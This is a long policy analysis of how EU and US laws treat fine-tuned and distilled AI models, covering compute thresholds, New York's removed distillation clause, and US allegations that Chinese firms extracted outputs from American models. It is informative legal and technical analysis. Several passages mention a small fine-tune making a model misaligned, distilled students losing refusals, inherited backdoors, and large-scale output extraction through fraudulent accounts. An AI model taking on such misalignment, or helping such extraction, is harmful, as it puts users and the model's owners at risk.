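Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indication is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

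The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. When a company continues to train all of a model's weights in the usual way, the threshold is a third of the number of tokens the original model was trained on. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 5 trillion tokens.

Very little fine-tuning comes close. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, estimate that Meta's supervised fine-tuning of the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 took about 1 percent as much compute as its pretraining. They also cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of R1's total compute on the later training that taught it to reason. If an outside company had done that training, it would have used

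20 / 80 = 25%

of the original model's compute. Even the work that turned an ordinary language model into one of the best-known reasoning models would have fallen short of a third.

A modifier may not know how much compute the original provider used. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

| Original model | Usual threshold for the modification | Threshold if the original compute is unknown |
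|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, without systemic risk | One third of the original's training compute | About 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| With systemic risk | One third of the original's training compute | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

For a model above the legal threshold, the fallback used when its training compute is unknown is always lower than a third of the actual compute. Erben and colleagues put the pretraining of the large Llama 3 at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an outsider would have to use about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it before becoming its provider. If Meta had kept the figure secret and nobody could estimate it, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough. Modifiers therefore have a reason to find out how much compute the original provider used.

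Once a modifier becomes a provider, its general duties apply only to its own changes. It must document the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large change would alter the risk.

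The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), published that April, had proposed fixed thresholds of about 3 × 10²¹ and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It also included a rule, absent from the final text, for modifications that push a model's total past 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, but the addition is only 31 percent of the original, so the one-third criterion does not make the company a provider. The original provider never had to assess the model for systemic risk, because its version was below the threshold. This gap affects only originals trained with between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission could close it in a particular case by finding the change significant anyway.

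### A light fine-tune

In the experiments by Askin and colleagues, fine-tuning on only 4,100 harmful answers was enough to make Llama-3.1-8B misaligned. If each example had about 500 tokens and the model saw each one once, the fine-tuning took

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (4,100 × 500) ≈ 10¹⁷ FLOP

The one-third criterion for this model is 2.4 × 10²³, more than two million times as much. A company that released the misaligned model would not become its provider under that criterion. Meta would remain the provider of the original model, but Meta would not have made the change.

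The underlying test might not help either, because it is based on generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A model can become far more likely to give bad medical advice without becoming more capable, and a model of this size would not normally count as a systemic risk.

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the modified model's behaviour with the original's. Evaluators could compare the two models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. Such a comparison could detect Askin and colleagues' fine-tune if the questions covered misaligned behaviour. But it would take more work than multiplying a few numbers, and the study does not settle how large a difference should count. Pacchiardi and colleagues also discuss stand-ins that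 are easier to measure, such as compute, but they know of no technique that can predict from the amount of fine-tuning how much a model's behaviour will change, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines presents the high threshold as a deliberate choice that lets most developers build on existing models without much paperwork. That aim is reasonable for documentation, since a small change needs little of it, but the threshold works less well for deciding who must check a model for faults.

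When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's own service, the customer might not count as the modifier. The Commission decides case by case and treats control of the weights as an important factor. If the original provider counts as the modifier, it remains responsible for the fine-tuned version.

### Which computation counts towards a student

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, only "compute directly contributing to parameter updates" counts, which means the training run itself. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, a provider must add up "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The compute used to generate training text contributes to the student model's capabilities but does not itself update the student's weights, so on an ordinary reading it counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold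 but not the 10²³ one.

The annex to the guidelines gives more detailed rules for the 10²⁵ threshold:

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Training the student | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher | No |
| Training existing weights from which the student starts | Yes |

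The items that providers may leave out explicitly include "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation", where "parent" means teacher. This applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so it also covers a model that serves as its own teacher. The Commission makes no exception for a teacher that belongs to another company.

If a developer starts the student from an existing base model, the compute used to train that model counts, whoever paid for it. A developer that removes some of its teacher's weights and then repairs the smaller model by distillation would also have to count the teacher's training compute, because the student starts from the teacher's weights.

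Some secondary accounts do not distinguish these cases. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the original model's compute must be taken into account for distilled and quantised versions of models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. This is correct for quantised models, which have the same weights stored less precisely, but wrong for a student model that takes only text from its teacher. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting the compute of teacher models and attributes the same view to the Commission's April draft. That draft counted the compute used to generate synthetic data but did not mention the compute used to train the teacher.

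Leaving out the teacher's training compute can make a student seem less capable than it is, because the student may owe much of its ability to that training. But if that compute counted in full, every student of a systemic-risk model would be presumed to have systemic risk, including one with 100 million weights that can barely hold a conversation. The student's developer would also need to know the teacher's training compute, which the teacher's owner may keep secret.

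Erben and colleagues would count soft-label distillation, because the teacher's probabilities form part of the student's training loop, but not the generation of datasets that other developers could reuse. The Commission instead considers whether the data is publicly accessible, so it counts a private dataset even if it could be used to train many other models. The annex does not mention on-policy distillation, but both models' computation contributes to the student's abilities, so under the general rule it should count towards the 10²⁵ threshold.

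### A student of the developer's own teacher

Suppose a company has a teacher with 400 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it is presumed to have systemic risk. The company trains a student with 8 billion weights from scratch on 10 trillion tokens of web text. It also uses the teacher to generate 1 trillion tokens, discards half and trains the student on the rest. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so the estimate for generation is 2 × P × D, where P is the teacher's number of weights.

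| Step | FLOP | Counts towards 10²³ | Counts towards 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student on web text | 4.8 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes |
| Training the student on the teacher's text | 0.24 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes |
| Generating the teacher's text | 8 × 10²³ | No | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 360 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Total that counts | | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

The student is a general-purpose model but is far below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Generating its data took more computation than training it, because the teacher is fifty times as large. The teacher would have to generate about 12 trillion tokens to push the student past the threshold. That amount is large but conceivable, since DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's models, though not necessarily with such a large teacher.

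But the arithmetic may not be decisive when one company makes both models. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run. Anything the same provider later develops from that run "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". The Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

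If the student counted as part of the teacher's lifecycle, the company would owe the systemic-risk duties for the student even though it is a small model. The student in this example had a large pretraining run of its own, which suggests it is a separate model. If the company had instead made the student by cutting down the teacher's weights, it would look more like a later stage of the teacher. Many students fall between these two cases, and the guidelines do not settle their status.

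A company could also keep a very large teacher internal and release only the students. The Act's preamble states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the Act's duties, even though ordinary models used purely internally can be exempt. The guidelines also treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others. It is debatable whether producing training data is such a process. If it is not, and the preamble's statement is not enough by itself to cover the teacher, nobody would owe a systemic-risk assessment for either model. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of compute creates incentives to comply with its wording while avoiding its purpose.

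### A student trained on a competitor's outputs

Suppose that a different company buys the same trillion tokens from the teacher's owner and trains an identical student. The count is still 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the data is private and the teacher's own training is left out, but the buyer may not know how large the teacher is. The April draft let providers use "reasonable estimates" for synthetic data from third parties if they recorded their method. The final guidelines omit that passage and contain only a general rule that an estimate should, in the provider's best judgement, be accurate to within 30 percent.

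In this example, the uncertainty about the teacher's size hardly matters. If the buyer thinks the teacher has between 200 and 800 billion weights, generation took between 4 × 10²³ and 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the total stays below 2.2 × 10²⁴. A buyer whose total was near 10²⁵ would find it harder to tell whether it had crossed that threshold, especially if its supplier generated many samples for each one it sold.

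If a company trains a model on outputs bought from a competitor, its duties depend on the new model's own compute and abilities, even if that model closely imitates the competitor's. The company has not modified the competitor's model, because it has not changed that model's weights. The two models also cannot belong to the same lifecycle, because different providers developed them.

The buyer has even fewer duties if it starts from an open base model. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 10 billion bought tokens takes 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 1/500 of the compute that would normally make the buyer a provider. The buyer would probably have none of the duties for general-purpose models, even if the competitor's model has systemic risk.

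If the competitor's outputs were already on a public website, the compute used to generate them would not be counted. The Commission's reason is that such data "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". This exclusion is practical, but it oddly rewards publication. A student model that took 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, on private data that took another 8 × 10²³ FLOP to generate, is above the 10²⁵ threshold, but it would be below it if the same data came from a public source. The annex does not address whether a developer could publish its own synthetic data just before training to get the lower figure.

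The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) argues that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation and specialised small models improve. Erben and colleagues give the example of a model with 1.3 billion weights, whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45 to 68 percent after fine-tuning on good synthetic data, using about 2 percent of its original compute. Models once needed about 34 billion weights to score 80 percent on that test. They caution that small models still lack the flexibility of large ones across subjects, but recommend raising the systemic-risk threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ because they think the lower figure covers too many older models for regulators to examine properly. Regulation of more student models would then depend on the Commission's power to designate models individually.

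### Reusing a safety assessment

A company that uses the "similarly safe or safer" classification in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice can rely partly on an older assessment of a reference model if the new model shows no sign of greater risk. The company also does not have to publish a summary of its safety report or bring in independent outside evaluators.

The reference model must itself have passed the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. The company must also know enough about the model's architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code presumes this knowledge for a company's own models, so a developer can use its own teacher as the reference for a student. A company that has only bought a competitor's outputs would rarely know enough about the competitor's model to do the same.

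This matters only for a student that has systemic-risk duties, because its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, it belongs to its teacher's lifecycle, or the Commission has designated it. Being small helps such a student meet one condition, because a smaller student will usually score no higher than its teacher on tests of dangerous abilities. If an earlier evaluation found that the teacher could not help anyone make a biological weapon, for example, that is good evidence that the student can't either.

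An earlier finding that the teacher reliably refuses such requests is much weaker evidence. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B became much less safe after training on a safer teacher's responses. A company in that position could reuse the assessment of the teacher's abilities, but it should test refusals again on the student before calling it similarly safe. The teacher's assessment also doesn't protect against faults the assessors missed. If the teacher has an undetected backdoor, comparing the student with the teacher could make the same backdoor in the student look normal.

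### What the public summary reveals about synthetic data

The Commission published its template for the training-data summary on 24 July 2025 (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*). The template's section on synthetic data requires a provider to state whether it generated data with AI to train the model, or had someone else do so, particularly for distillation. If so, the provider must give the type of data, such as text or images, and name any general-purpose models on the market that generated it. It must also provide information about any other models it used, including its own unreleased ones.

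A provider that distils a competitor's model therefore has to name that model publicly. This duty is based on origin, but it covers only the immediate teacher. To learn which models taught the teacher, a reader would need the teacher's own summary, and an unreleased teacher has none. A provider can also name only the sources it knows about. The developers of DR Tulu, whose paper attributed the training data to OpenAI's models, might have named those models and missed Anthropic's. A ready-made dataset from a supplier may instead belong under the template's heading for private third-party data, where a reader would learn less about how the supplier made it.

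According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template, a modifier that becomes a provider needs to describe only the data it used for the modification, but must also name the model it modified. Providers that continue training a model must update the summary every six months, or sooner if new data makes a material difference. Modifiers below the one-third criterion usually don't have to provide a summary, so the company that fine-tuned Llama on 10 billion tokens it bought could avoid naming the competitor.

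### Changes in 2026 and the Commission's powers

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The changes described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) do not alter the compute thresholds or the duties for general-purpose models, but they postpone the separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or law enforcement, to December 2027. Those rules could eventually require checks on a product built around a small student model, regardless of the model's compute.

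Mayer Brown gives two dates for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026. The Commission's official page dates them to 18 July 2025, and that text contains the 10²³ threshold that Mayer Brown describes. The 2026 dates are therefore probably mistakes, not evidence of a revision.

A new marking requirement may also eventually affect how providers count compute. Since 2 December 2026, providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video have had to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The Commission excludes public synthetic data from the count because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. Reliable marks would weaken that reason, and the Commission has noted that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.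 However, a mark showing only that a text came from AI would not identify the teacher model.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information from providers, evaluate their models, order them to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine them. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office expects to keep relying mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those fail.

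Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and this grace period covers their whole lifecycle. If a student model counts as a later stage of an older teacher's lifecycle, its developer could therefore claim the extra time for the student too. A student that counts as a separate model and is released after August 2025 has no grace period.

The Commission's power to evaluate models is the most useful for finding inherited faults, because it can test a student directly without first proving where the student's training data came from. The power to recall models is harder to apply to students. If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a faulty teacher, the order would presumably also cover students that count as the same model. It would not automatically cover another company's student, so the Commission would have to act against that company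 separately.

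## New York's distillation clause and its removal

The EU does not count a teacher's training compute when it decides what a student's developer must do. By contrast, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally treated some students as frontier models because they were distilled from one. Three months later Hochul signed an amendment that removed this clause, and the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 does not mention distillation.

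### What the clause covered

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and whose compute cost more than $100 million. The definition also included any model that a developer made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a model of that size and cost, if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million.

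The Act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger AI model, "or the output of a larger artificial intelligence model", to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Because output was enough, the clause covered a smaller model (the student) trained on text that a developer had bought or collected from the larger one (the teacher) through ordinary customer access. It did not cover a model that served as its own teacher, since the teacher had to be larger. It probably also excluded students whose teacher only graded their answers, because that is reinforcement learning rather than supervised learning, although such a grader can pass on a hidden trait. It also did not cover a student's student, because the teacher had to qualify through its own size and cost.

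Compute cost meant the cost of the final training run, at average US cloud prices when training began. A developer that spent $4 million training a student and $2 million generating the teacher's text would therefore have stayed under the $5 million limit. As cloud prices fell, more students would have dropped below it.

The Act's duties applied only to "large developers", meaning those that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. Before releasing such a model, a large developer had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, put safeguards in place and keep records of its tests. It could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as the death or serious injury of 100 people through a weapon or an autonomous crime. It also had to describe how it tested whether others could use its model to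 create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, so the distillation clause affected developers of teacher models as well as developers of student models.

An earlier New York State Senate draft of the clause had no $5 million limit, so a large developer would have had to meet the full duties for even its cheapest qualifying student models. The draft already exempted companies that had spent less than $100 million on frontier models, so adding the limit mainly helped large developers, not start-ups.

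### The two texts compared

The New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) repeals and replaces the original article. It uses the definition of a frontier model in California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces.

| Provision | Signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute | A general-purpose "foundation model" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
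| Distilled model | Included if its compute cost more than $5 million | No provision |
| Later fine-tuning and modification | No rule for adding it; cost covers only the final training run | Added to the operations used in the original training |
| Who owes the main duties | A developer that has spent over $100 million on frontier models | A frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue the previous year |
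| Use of the model to create another frontier model | Developer must describe its tests for this | No specific requirement |
| Release despite unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No such prohibition |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The original Act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. She signed the amendment on 27 March, so the distillation clause was apparently in force for eight days.

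Under the amended Act, a company that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning has a frontier model, because the total, 1.1 × 10²⁶, exceeds the Act's threshold. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that later training could push a model over the threshold this way. If a different company does the later training, the model still passes the threshold, but the Act defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model. Neither company has done so. Read literally, the Act then imposes no duties on anyone for the model. California's text has the same gap.

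The revenue test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers, so a bank with billions in revenue has no obligations for a small student model. The test includes affiliates' revenue, so a large group cannot avoid it by using a small subsidiary. A start-up that has trained a frontier model but earns only $50 million must publish a basic report on the model and report serious incidents. However, the Act provides for the attorney general to seek penalties only from large frontier developers. While the change was still a proposal, Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* noted that it would remove major duties from developers with powerful models and little revenue.

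### A $6 million student under each version

Suppose a developer trains a student from scratch on text from a frontier teacher, and the final training run costs $6 million. The student is smaller than the teacher and has similar capabilities. A model exactly at both of the original limits, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, would get 10¹⁸ operations for each dollar. At that price the student took

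(6 × 10⁶) × 10¹⁸ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

which is 6 percent of the threshold.

| Who trains the student | Signed text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's developer | The student is a frontier model, and the developer owes the full duties for it | The student is not a frontier model, and the developer owes no duties for it |
| An unrelated firm with no other frontier models | The student is a frontier model, but the firm is not a large developer and owes no duties | The student is not a frontier model, and the firm owes no duties |

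Under the signed text, the teacher's developer already counted as a large developer because the teacher alone had cost more than $100 million. The unrelated firm had spent $6 million on frontier models. It would have had to train 17 students at that cost, for a total of $102 million, before it had any duties.

Under the signed Act, if the teacher's developer sold all its rights in the student, the buyer became the large developer and took over the duties. A firm that bought the student would therefore have owed duties that a firm training an identical model did not. Duties under the clause depended only partly on the student's origin, because they also depended on its cost and abilities and on how much its developer had spent.

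Under the amended text, a student model's status depends on whether it contains the teacher's weights. If the teacher's developer makes the student by removing parts of the teacher and training what remains, the original training should count, and the student is probably a frontier model. If an unrelated firm does the same with a teacher whose weights are public, the firm still has no obligations, because it has not used 10²⁶ operations itself.

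A teacher's developer with more than $500 million in revenue must still assess catastrophic risks from the teacher. But the amended Act's definition of such a risk requires an incident "involving a frontier model", so it would not cover a case where the $6 million student alone helped someone make a biological weapon. The signed Act's broader definition of critical harm could include a weapon or a crime by any AI model if the release of a frontier model had materially enabled it.

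### The case for a duty based on distillation

The best argument for the clause is that a student model can gain expensive abilities cheaply. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the teacher. A threshold based on the student's own training doesn't account for those abilities, so a company could avoid the release duties by keeping its teacher internal and releasing only the student, as it might in the EU.

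Maldonado (2026) warns in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that students may inherit a frontier system's capabilities but lose other features. The experiments on refusals support this concern, since some students complied with harmful requests far more often than their teachers did. That is a good reason to test students separately, and a distillation clause at least identifies small models that deserve a closer look.

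LawAI, which studies AI law, recommended in comments to a California working group that lawmakers combine compute thresholds with other tools, including multiple definitions. It said they should judge a definition partly by how well it tracks risk and resists circumvention. The distillation clause was a second definition. It would have worked reasonably well against a large developer trying to avoid its duties by releasing student models. It would have done little about cheap copying by outsiders, because most of them would not have spent $100 million on frontier models.

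The clause also targeted capability, so it might not have covered faults such as a tendency to delete files, which a student model can inherit without matching its teacher's abilities.

### The case against it

The Act did not say how similar a student's capabilities had to be to its teacher's for the clause to apply. If a student matched its teacher in mathematics but wrote much worse code, a developer could reasonably argue either way. The blogger Zvi, in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, asked an OpenAI model, o3-pro, how many distillations had cost over $5 million by mid-2025. Its answer was probably none, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a possible exception if its capabilities were similar enough. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but the uncertainty about Haiku illustrates the problem. Lawmakers could have named a set of tests and a minimum score, though they would have needed to update both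 as models improved.

A developer also cannot know how similar a student model will be to its teacher until the student has been trained. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. In doing so, the department must consider whether a definition is simple, whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify it. A distillation clause does poorly on all three criteria. Training compute is also hard for outsiders to verify, but a developer can estimate it in advance.

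Developers may not know which model was the teacher. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a developer that uses a GPT model to create data for a small specialised model, then uses the small model to produce a large amount of data for other training. It is unclear whether a model trained on that larger dataset would count as derived from GPT under the Act. Even a developer that can identify the teacher may not know whether that model cost more than $100 million. An honest developer could therefore have broken the law unknowingly. A duty to keep records and make reasonable enquiries would reduce this problem, but would not help with older datasets of unknown origin.

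The objection about small developers was much weaker. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, said on its campaign page *Don’t let the RAISE Act drive New York’s innovators, researchers, and businesses* that the Act would regulate anyone who spent more than $5 million on a distilled model, but left out the $100 million test. Zvi also quotes a trade group that called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups", and replies that none of those startups would have had to do anything.

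The AI Alliance argued, more persuasively, that developers who publish their models could not foresee every risk from models that other people trained on their outputs. The Act's testing requirement was narrower than the Alliance suggested, since it covered only the creation of another frontier model. The Act also held a developer responsible for harm inflicted by another person only if that person's conduct was foreseeable and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm. Still, a company that publishes its weights has little control over what others train, and some companies might have kept their models closed to avoid the risk.

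### No stated reason for removing the clause

*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes a passage from Hochul's approval message in which she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". That objection could apply to the phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities", but the quoted passage does not mention distillation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the amendments addressed the governor's concerns by aligning the Act with California's law.

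The legislature's ten findings in the amendment do not explain the removal either. They closely follow California's but omit two relevant ones. One is about sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, and the other is that models from such companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

The clause probably disappeared because Hochul replaced the whole text. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), she proposed crossing out the original Act and substituting wording nearly identical to California's. California had already narrowed its own bill, partly by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Technology companies lobbied hard over the New York bill, but that does not show that they asked for this deletion.

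Some summaries do not reflect the change. An article in the National Law Review describes the revenue test as a way to match California's law but still lists distilled models as covered. Cooley correctly reports that the amendment removed them.

### Other American laws

Illinois has since adopted a similar law, signed by Governor J.B. Pritzker on 6 July 2026, that also takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. But the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly defines a frontier model as California does, without a distillation clause. So none of the three state laws makes distillation a trigger for safety duties. The pending federal Deterring American AI Model Theft Act does mention distillation, but according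 to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, its consequences are public listing and sanctions for those responsible for extracting models.

The number of potential teacher models is growing. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. States that want to cover student models trained on their outputs could use reviews that are already scheduled. California's first recommended definitions are due by 1 January 2027, and New York's new AI office must include any recommended changes in its annual reports from 2028.

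The New York office can also make rules, and the amended Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements. It could perhaps ask large frontier developers to report which student models they have trained from their frontier models. The legislature would almost certainly have to change the definition again to extend the Act's duties to an unrelated firm with a $6 million student model.

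## American model outputs in Chinese models: terms of use and proof of origin

Distillation does not trigger safety duties under any American state law, but AI companies restrict it through the terms their customers accept. The federal government now treats breaches of those terms as a security matter. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accusing six Chinese companies of copying American models.

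### The allegations and the evidence

The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok since at least late 2024, in breach of the owners' terms of use. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they call it the "critical core" of these companies' AI development.

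Some of the accusations name both the model that supplied the outputs and the model trained on them. Moonshot allegedly used GPT-4o's outputs to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5's to train Kimi K3. But the agencies mostly list models and skills for each company, without logs or test results that an outsider could check. They also think the Chinese government probably knew, though SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this is an inference, with no direct evidence of state direction. At least one entry on Moonshot's list, GPT-oss-20b, looks harmless because OpenAI released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone train on the model's outputs.

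Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives more detail on three of the six companies. It reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Why Anthropic blames this company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewriting of political questions | Request data led to specific researchers |
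| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision | Request data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure and the company's product roadmap |

Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. If its account is right, it shows who asked the questions, but not whether the answers were used to train a released model. The MiniMax case comes closest to showing this, because Anthropic saw the collection under way before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the timing cannot show which answers ended up in the training data.

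Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects. If so, some of a Chinese model's political caution could have come from text that an American model wrote on request, and the nationality of the model that produced the training text would not reliably predict the politics of the model trained on it.

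It is harder to judge whether distillation is the core of these companies' work. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are under 1 percent of the three companies' total and negligible beside the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek pretrained V3 on. But post-training needs much less data. DeepSeek made its small distilled models with about 800,000 samples, so 150,000 good answers could matter a great deal at that stage. Other American models may also have supplied answers.

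The agencies also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek's report on V3 did state that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. And the data itself would have been cheap. At $15 per million output tokens, the list price of Claude's Sonnet models in 2025, a billion tokens cost $15,000, and it would take

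$5.6 million / $15 per million tokens ≈ 373 billion tokens

to double the quoted figure. If distillation saved DeepSeek a lot of money, it did so by sparing the company research that the American developers had already paid for.

### Dates that do not fit

The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek has updated R1 once and V3 several times, and most of the 12 models came out after the original R1 and V3.

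| DeepSeek release | Date | Listed American models that became available since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o (both already available) |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | None |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same day |
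| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | None |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not names of OpenAI models. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025.

No Claude, Gemini or Grok model on the list can have contributed to the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. They could have contributed only to the later updates. Even then, Claude Sonnet 4 came out only six days before R1-0528, and GPT-5 only two weeks before V3.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September, outside the period the agencies give, and the first DeepSeek release that could plausibly have used it is V3.2. A similar problem affects MiniMax, whose M2 came out three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro, one of its alleged teachers.

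The most likely explanation is that the agencies used "R1", "V3" and "M2" loosely for whole families of models and gave the wrong end date for DeepSeek's campaign. That would not refute the accusation. But a duty based on origin has to apply to a particular student model, and this list does not show which DeepSeek release was trained on the outputs of which American model.

### The replies

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the US claims unfounded and attributed the country's progress in AI to self-reliance.

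Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports a fuller answer from the commerce ministry. A spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese firms. The spokesperson added that some American companies have disclosed distilling many Chinese models. This is true of NVIDIA, which used several Chinese models as teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. But DeepSeek's licence allows distillation, whereas the American accusation concerns outputs taken against the owner's terms.

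DeepSeek had answered an earlier, narrower accusation. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that during peer review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers stated that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. That statement does not cover Claude, Gemini or the later updates, so it could be true even if most of the agencies' list is right.

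### Capability without safeguards

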